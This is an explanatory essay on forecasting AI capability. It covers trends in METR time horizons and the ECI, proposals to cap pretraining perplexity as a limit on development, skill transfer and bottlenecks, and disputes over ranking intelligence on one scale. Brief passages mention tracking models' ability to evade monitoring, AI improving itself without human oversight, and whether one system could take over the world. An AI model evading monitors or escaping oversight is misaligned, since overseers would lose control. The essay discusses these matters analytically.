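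Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, which seems to support the acceleration. Lewis suspects that METR's results share the same fault. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, and the longer ones string many steps together. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent a step it completes the task 61 per cent of the time. Small, steady improvement would therefore look much faster once models moved from short tasks to long ones, and Lewis finds the bend in the trend at about that point.

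Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, because real acceleration would look similar. Comparing companies gives some reason to think that part of the acceleration was real. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes, that in 2024 only OpenAI's trend steepened enough to speed up the frontier. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If the scale alone had caused the change, both companies' trends should have steepened at about the same score. A milder version of Lewis's explanation is still possible, because tests that favour reasoning would steepen each company's trend when that company expanded its reasoning training.

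Time horizons have a more obvious problem with intervals. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis thinks it more sensible to count doublings, because the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them. That time also varies a great deal between people. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks from METR's own code.

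The steady rise of the ECI and the exponential growth of time horizons appear to conflict much less when horizon growth is counted in doublings. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year while time horizons grow tenfold, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, and the two graphs show the same progress in different units.

This objection weakens claims of "acceleration" more than it weakens forecasts of particular scores. A forecaster could stretch parts of the ECI scale, adjust the trend and the conversion formula to match, and still predict 68 per cent on the same benchmark. But the forecaster can't assume that a straight line will stay straight, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The only justification for extending the line is that it has predicted well before.

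### One scale as a speed limit

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed using measurements of this kind to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure taken after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A loss of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

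Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The idea has some appeal because loss can keep falling after exam scores have reached their maximum. Loss also showed a sharp acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

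Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these approximate figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's own index:

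| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, by a margin equal to more than a year of progress at the old pace. Yet it scores 12 points below o3 on the index, because o3 was trained with far more reinforcement learning.

The second drawback is that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains or tests the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Comparing companies is difficult even without cheating. If two models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage,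 and one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any limit.

Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this concern but still think a limit would be better than none.

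Anthropic's alternative is to track general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's stated aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and a general index is only indirectly related to that. A model could get much better at evading monitors without moving far on the index, or move far on the index without getting much better at evading monitors. Several measures are harder to turn into a simple rule than a single index, but a company would also find it harder to satisfy them all while evading the rule's purpose.

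The two kinds of scale already diverge in 2026. Loss has broken sharply from its trend, while the ECI and METR's own index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A forecaster who extended the loss curve would expect a much more eventful 2027 than one who extended the ECI.

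### What to expect if skills transfer, and if they don't

A forecaster also has to decide what a rising index implies for skills that it doesn't cover. Suppose that a developer spends 8 units a year on coding, 6 on mathematics and 1 on research judgment, and that the index tests only coding and mathematics. As in the earlier toy model of practice, each skill gains from its own spending plus a fraction of the spending on the others. The table scales the gains so that the index rises by 15 points a year either way:

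| Skill | Spending | Annual gain if half transfers | Annual gain if nothing transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 15.7 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| Research judgment | 1 | 10.9 | 2.1 |

The index looks the same in both cases. Suppose today's model scores 32 per cent on a test of judgment with a slope of 0.1. A forecaster who assumed that judgment would keep pace with the index would predict a score of 90 per cent in two years. The model would reach 81 per cent with strong transfer, making the forecast a little early, but only 42 per cent with no transfer.

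If transfer is strong, a forecaster can rely on the index for most untested skills and should expect dangerous skills to improve even if no developer trains them. If developers must train each skill separately, the forecaster would do better to track their spending and forecast each skill from its own trend.

In the second case, the weakest necessary skill is the bottleneck. Suppose a project requires an agent to monitor a training run and to write code for serving the model, with OpenAI's success rates of 79 per cent for the monitoring and 25 per cent for the code. If the two are independent, the agent completes the whole project 20 per cent of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 25 per cent, but raising the success rate for the serving code to 79 per cent would raise it to 62 per cent.

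Bottlenecks limit speed in the same way. If a research project takes 90 hours of coding and experiments and 10 hours of judgment, and AI does the first part 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours instead of 100, which makes it about nine times as fast. No further improvement in coding or experiments could make it more than ten times as fast, because the judgment would still take 10 hours.

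Research judgment is the most likely bottleneck, since a computer can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice, and models did badly on tasks that are hard to check this way in both METR's and Epoch's tests. It may not be the only bottleneck, because OpenAI's 25 per cent figure concerns serving models, which is a programming task. A bottleneck also might not last. As models get better at everything else, a developer gains more by fixing the weakest skill, so money will move towards it. A forecaster then needs to estimate how much that skill costs to improve, which the index doesn't show.

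## The dispute over whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

A forecast of the year AI will overtake people assumes that people and machines can be ranked on one scale. Some critics reject that assumption, so they would not accept the forecast even if the trend behind it were perfectly steady. Their arguments concern three separate claims: that scores on different tasks correlate, that one cause underlies the correlations, and that one scale extends far above the human range. An argument can refute one of these claims without affecting the other two.

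In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against ranking minds on one scale. He lists eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has a test that would rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

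This is mainly an argument against the third claim. Kelly allows that animals might have some general intelligence that nobody has learned to measure, so the example does not show that abilities do not correlate.

### Smarter without a single scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the reply's author, because they are better at each of those skills.

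Mathematicians call this dominance. One set of scores dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Some invented scores show the difference it makes:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| System A | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| System B | 95 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 41 |

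System A beats the person at all three abilities, so it ranks higher however we weight them. System B ranks higher than the person if the abilities count equally, and lower if planning counts for more. Kelly is right that "smarter" has no definite meaning when we compare System B with the person, but wrong about System A.

A reader of the Princeton reply objects that everyone knows the component skills of centre field, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. The objection is fair, because dominance removes the need for weights but not the need to decide which abilities to compare, and a longer list makes dominance harder to achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence partly avoids the problem because it requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, not in every one.

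*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper, applies reasoning like Kelly's to size. "Larger than a human" could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth times the square of height. The paper grants in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people in "narrow dimensions", but concludes that talk of larger-than-human machines makes no sense, because any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

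An aircraft carrier is larger than a person on all of these measures, so the reasoning must be faulty. But the parody doesn't show that intelligence resembles size. Height, volume and weight tend to rise together, and everyone agrees how to measure them. Logic alone can't settle whether a machine's mental abilities will all rise past the human level, because that depends on facts about machines.

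The Princeton reply predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. How soon that would lead to dominance depends on how uneven the machines' abilities are. Suppose a machine's lead over people follows a bell curve across tasks. If the average lead is one standard deviation, the machine is ahead on 84 per cent of tasks but has only a 3 per cent chance of being ahead on all of 20 independent tasks. If the average lead grows to three standard deviations, that chance rises to 97 per cent. But if the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average lead, the machine will stay ahead on only 84 per cent of tasks however much it improves.

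AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* proposes that AI will have reached general intelligence once nobody can find a way in which it is less capable than people. It concedes that people may not meet this standard when compared with chimpanzees, but argues that this hardly matters, because people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

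The philosopher Kenny Easwaran agrees with much of this but thinks that even very skilled systems will keep making mistakes that look stupid and do them real harm. The systems may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people learn to turn on the light in a dark room. He thinks these weaknesses would make a dangerous AI stranger than most accounts suggest, but would not make it safe.

### How much the choice of weights matters

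In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case than Kelly's. They reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one line from less to more intelligent. A graph of intelligence growing exponentially depends on this model, because it needs a single quantity for its vertical axis.

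Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general when it works for more goals and environments. To express it as a number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model for doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

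How much the results differ depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. Suppose two researchers each add up *n* tests, with no test in common, and any two of the tests correlate at *r*. Their totals then correlate at

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten tests in each total, the totals correlate at 0.89 for people (at *r* = 0.45 between tests) and 0.96 for language models (at *r* = 0.73). If the tests correlated at only 0.05, the totals would correlate at 0.34. The choice of tests therefore makes little difference to how people rank against each other, or how language models do, as long as the tests resemble those researchers already use.

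The argument is much stronger when people and machines are ranked on the same scale. The four-ability version of the ECI showed that a researcher could put either group on top by changing the mix of science questions and abstract puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that common tests leave out much of what brains do, such as seeing, grasping objects and responding to other people's emotions.

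They also doubt the second claim, that a single capacity lies behind performance in many fields. Their weakest point concerns the first claim. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they call the correlations between different human skills poor, which is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests.

Someone can doubt that mental abilities have a common cause without doubting that they are correlated, as Thomson showed with dice. A post in The New Atlantis, for example, praises Kelly's essay and complains that belief in *g* treats an abstraction as if it were a thing, but its postscript grants that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others.

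The "strange" in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's title refers to patterns of strength and weakness that would be unfamiliar in a person. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a photograph by changing it in ways no person would notice. The program may be responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. A system could make such an error and still be intelligent, and it could score high on an IQ test without being able to do much else.

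Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to keep this mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities than to outperform people at virtually everything, because its architecture differs from the human brain's. That difference makes an uneven profile likely, but it doesn't imply that AI's weakest abilities will stay below human level on the tasks people care about.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

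Some AI researchers argue that differences between people are the wrong evidence, because everyone in the comparison already has general intelligence. They ask instead what separates people from chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people can learn to build ships, prove theorems and send probes to other planets. Evolution did not prepare people for any of these tasks separately, so the researchers infer that some improvement in the brain, or a set of improvements, helps with all of the tasks.

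A study of people alone could miss a correlation between abilities that appears when species are compared. Suppose people average 100 and chimpanzees average 20 on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 in both species, and the two scores are uncorrelated within each species. The correlation is then zero among people but 0.94 in a sample with equal numbers of people and chimpanzees.

But we can't tell from the 0.94 how many differences between the species produced it. A mix of old and new AI models yields a general factor in much the same way, although developers changed the models' size, data and training methods together. People also learn from earlier generations. In the discussion under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one participant points out that human society took a long time to become as powerful as it is and that building on the past was essential.

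The chimpanzee argument supports the first claim, extended from comparisons among people to comparisons between species. It leaves the second open, because many separate improvements could have made people better at many things. It gives some support to the third by showing that one species can far surpass another across a wide range of tasks, though whether anything could surpass people in a similar way is a separate question.

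### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that human intelligence is specialised. In a December 2025 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people seem general only to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, develop the same view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people overlook their own limits because they define generality by the tasks people can do and then treat themselves as the model of it.

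Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that in theory the brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, much like a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

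Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports them. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes, to store if it has no pattern, and nobody could learn that much. But nobody has any use for such a rule, so being unable to learn it is a poor reason to call people specialised.

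Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine has the opposite weakness, because it makes generality too easy to achieve. An old home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory. The comparison leaves out how quickly people learn from limited experience, which sets them apart from such a computer.

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did propose a single scale for universal intelligence, in 2007. An agent's score is

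Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

where the sum runs over all computable environments, V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This is a principled way to choose weights, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, so some arbitrariness remains. There is also no general method for calculating K. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* in 2014, expects that people would score very low on a scale of this kind.

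Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about words. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes LeCun saying that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", and a commenter there points out that most people would call this artificial general intelligence. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. But a system may learn some tasks quickly and others slowly, so calculating an overall speed would again require deciding how much weight to give each task.

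LeCun therefore rejects people as the standard of generality but accepts a version of the third claim, that machines can go well beyond them. The practical disagreement is about how and when they will do so. In an interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human level. At a Davos meeting in January 2026, Hassabis also said AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

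In October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an all-powerful AI system could not suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because AI advances gradually in many fields. This is an argument against a sudden leap, but gradual progress could still take machines past people in all of those fields.

### Must a generalist fall behind?

Kelly also argues that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as specialists can, because every design involves trade-offs. Goldfeder and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument, in which a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, so the amount for each approaches zero. They doubt that an AI that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures will ever predict those structures better than a specialist.

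Their calculation leaves out transfer. In the earlier toy model of practice, a generalist with H hours and *n* tasks has an effective

H/n + t × H(n − 1)/n

hours on each task, where *t* is the fraction of practice that carries over. As *n* grows, this approaches tH, not zero. If a quarter of practice carries over, the generalist always has at least a quarter of the specialist's effective hours, and in that model at least half of the specialist's score. A budget four times as large would be enough to catch up.

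Goldfeder and colleagues reply in effect that training on one task sometimes harms performance on another (negative transfer). In AI, general models overtook specialised systems in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, so Kelly's rule is not universal, but chess engines are still far ahead of general models.

Kelly's trade-offs may also apply more to brains than to machines. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that constraints on evolved minds need not limit artificial ones. A larger brain, for example, needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, whereas a company with enough money can build a larger data centre.

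Three years before Kelly, Armstrong raised a similar worry, that generalists might turn out "pitifully inadequate" beside specialists. Armstrong noted that researchers had hoped for general intelligence since 1956 but had instead produced programs that each did one thing, such as playing chess or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That record should have made people less confident that general intelligence was feasible. This was a reasonable inference in 2014, but it is much weaker now that single models can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

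Armstrong also offered three counterarguments: engineers might connect specialists into a network, build a system that excelled at writing specialised programs, or approximate AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to do well across all computable environments. Each approach has a difficulty. Writing good programs for any task may already require general intelligence, and attempts to approximate AIXI had not achieved much.

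Specialists in a network may not work well together. In Armstrong's model, where a mind's power is the product of three abilities, joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) perfectly to a spatial one (5, 100, 5) would give (100, 100, 5) and raise the power from 2,500 to 50,000. But Armstrong imagines that the two might interfere so badly that they produce only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. Current language models can at least hand work to a chess engine or another program, which makes the pessimistic case less likely.

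Armstrong challenged the assumption, part of the third claim, that one system can be formidable at everything. Armstrong accepted that human abilities correlate, but attributed this to specialised modules that happen to go together, and warned that the abilities of AI systems need not correlate. Language models' abilities have since been found to correlate more strongly than people's. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible, and suggested that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of it and an overwhelming advantage in one field.

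### How far above people the scale could go

Kelly's last objection to a single scale is that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and people might already have reached it. But a machine doesn't need infinite intelligence to surpass people. The best chess engines are rated more than 650 points above the highest rating any person has reached, so people were far below the limit in chess.

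Forecasting is a less artificial example. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a tournament in which volunteers predicted political events. Their error was measured by the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect foresight and 0.5 for always answering 50 per cent. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would get these scores by always giving the true outcome a probability of about 65 and 57 per cent respectively.

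The best forecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, although they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. So most people fell well short of what was possible. But some events are too chaotic for anyone to foresee. An earlier study found that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and more intelligence might not have helped them much.

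Kelly also saw no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially, and wrote that it was not getting twice as smart even every ten years. METR's time horizons are now growing exponentially and have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024. But a doubled time horizon does not mean doubled intelligence, because the size of any gain depends on how the scale is built.

The journalist Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, thinks that chess has misled people about how far AI can go. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recalls that people once expected great chess to require abstract thought and clever strategy, but a special-purpose algorithm was enough. He speculated that programming or general reasoning might also be achieved with some surprisingly simple algorithm. Lee objects that, unlike chess, most important work depends on knowledge and not just computing power.

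Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she knows. Lee likewise expected AI to plateau around human level on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. The mathematical proofs of 2026 went beyond what people knew, but mathematicians don't need experiments. Lee's argument is stronger for inventions that require them, like the light bulb, for which Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials. Kelly similarly argues that no amount of thought about existing papers will reveal how cells age.

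When Lee put this problem to Bostrom, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer might need fewer experiments. The designer could choose, from many possible designs, one that would work even if some measurements were slightly wrong, like Lego bricks that click into place. This could save a lot of trial and error in engineering, but it is less help to a biologist who has to find out how an existing cell works.

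Lee thinks AI systems may well eventually surpass people at most or all mental tasks, but rejects the stronger thesis that a single system will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design rockets, so Lee expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best for chips.

This argument is about transfer, and therefore about whether one ability underlies success in different fields. But a single model can learn about both literature and rockets even if neither subject helps with the other. Separate systems will probably keep an advantage mainly where they have private knowledge, such as the patient records that helped a small hospital model beat much larger general ones.
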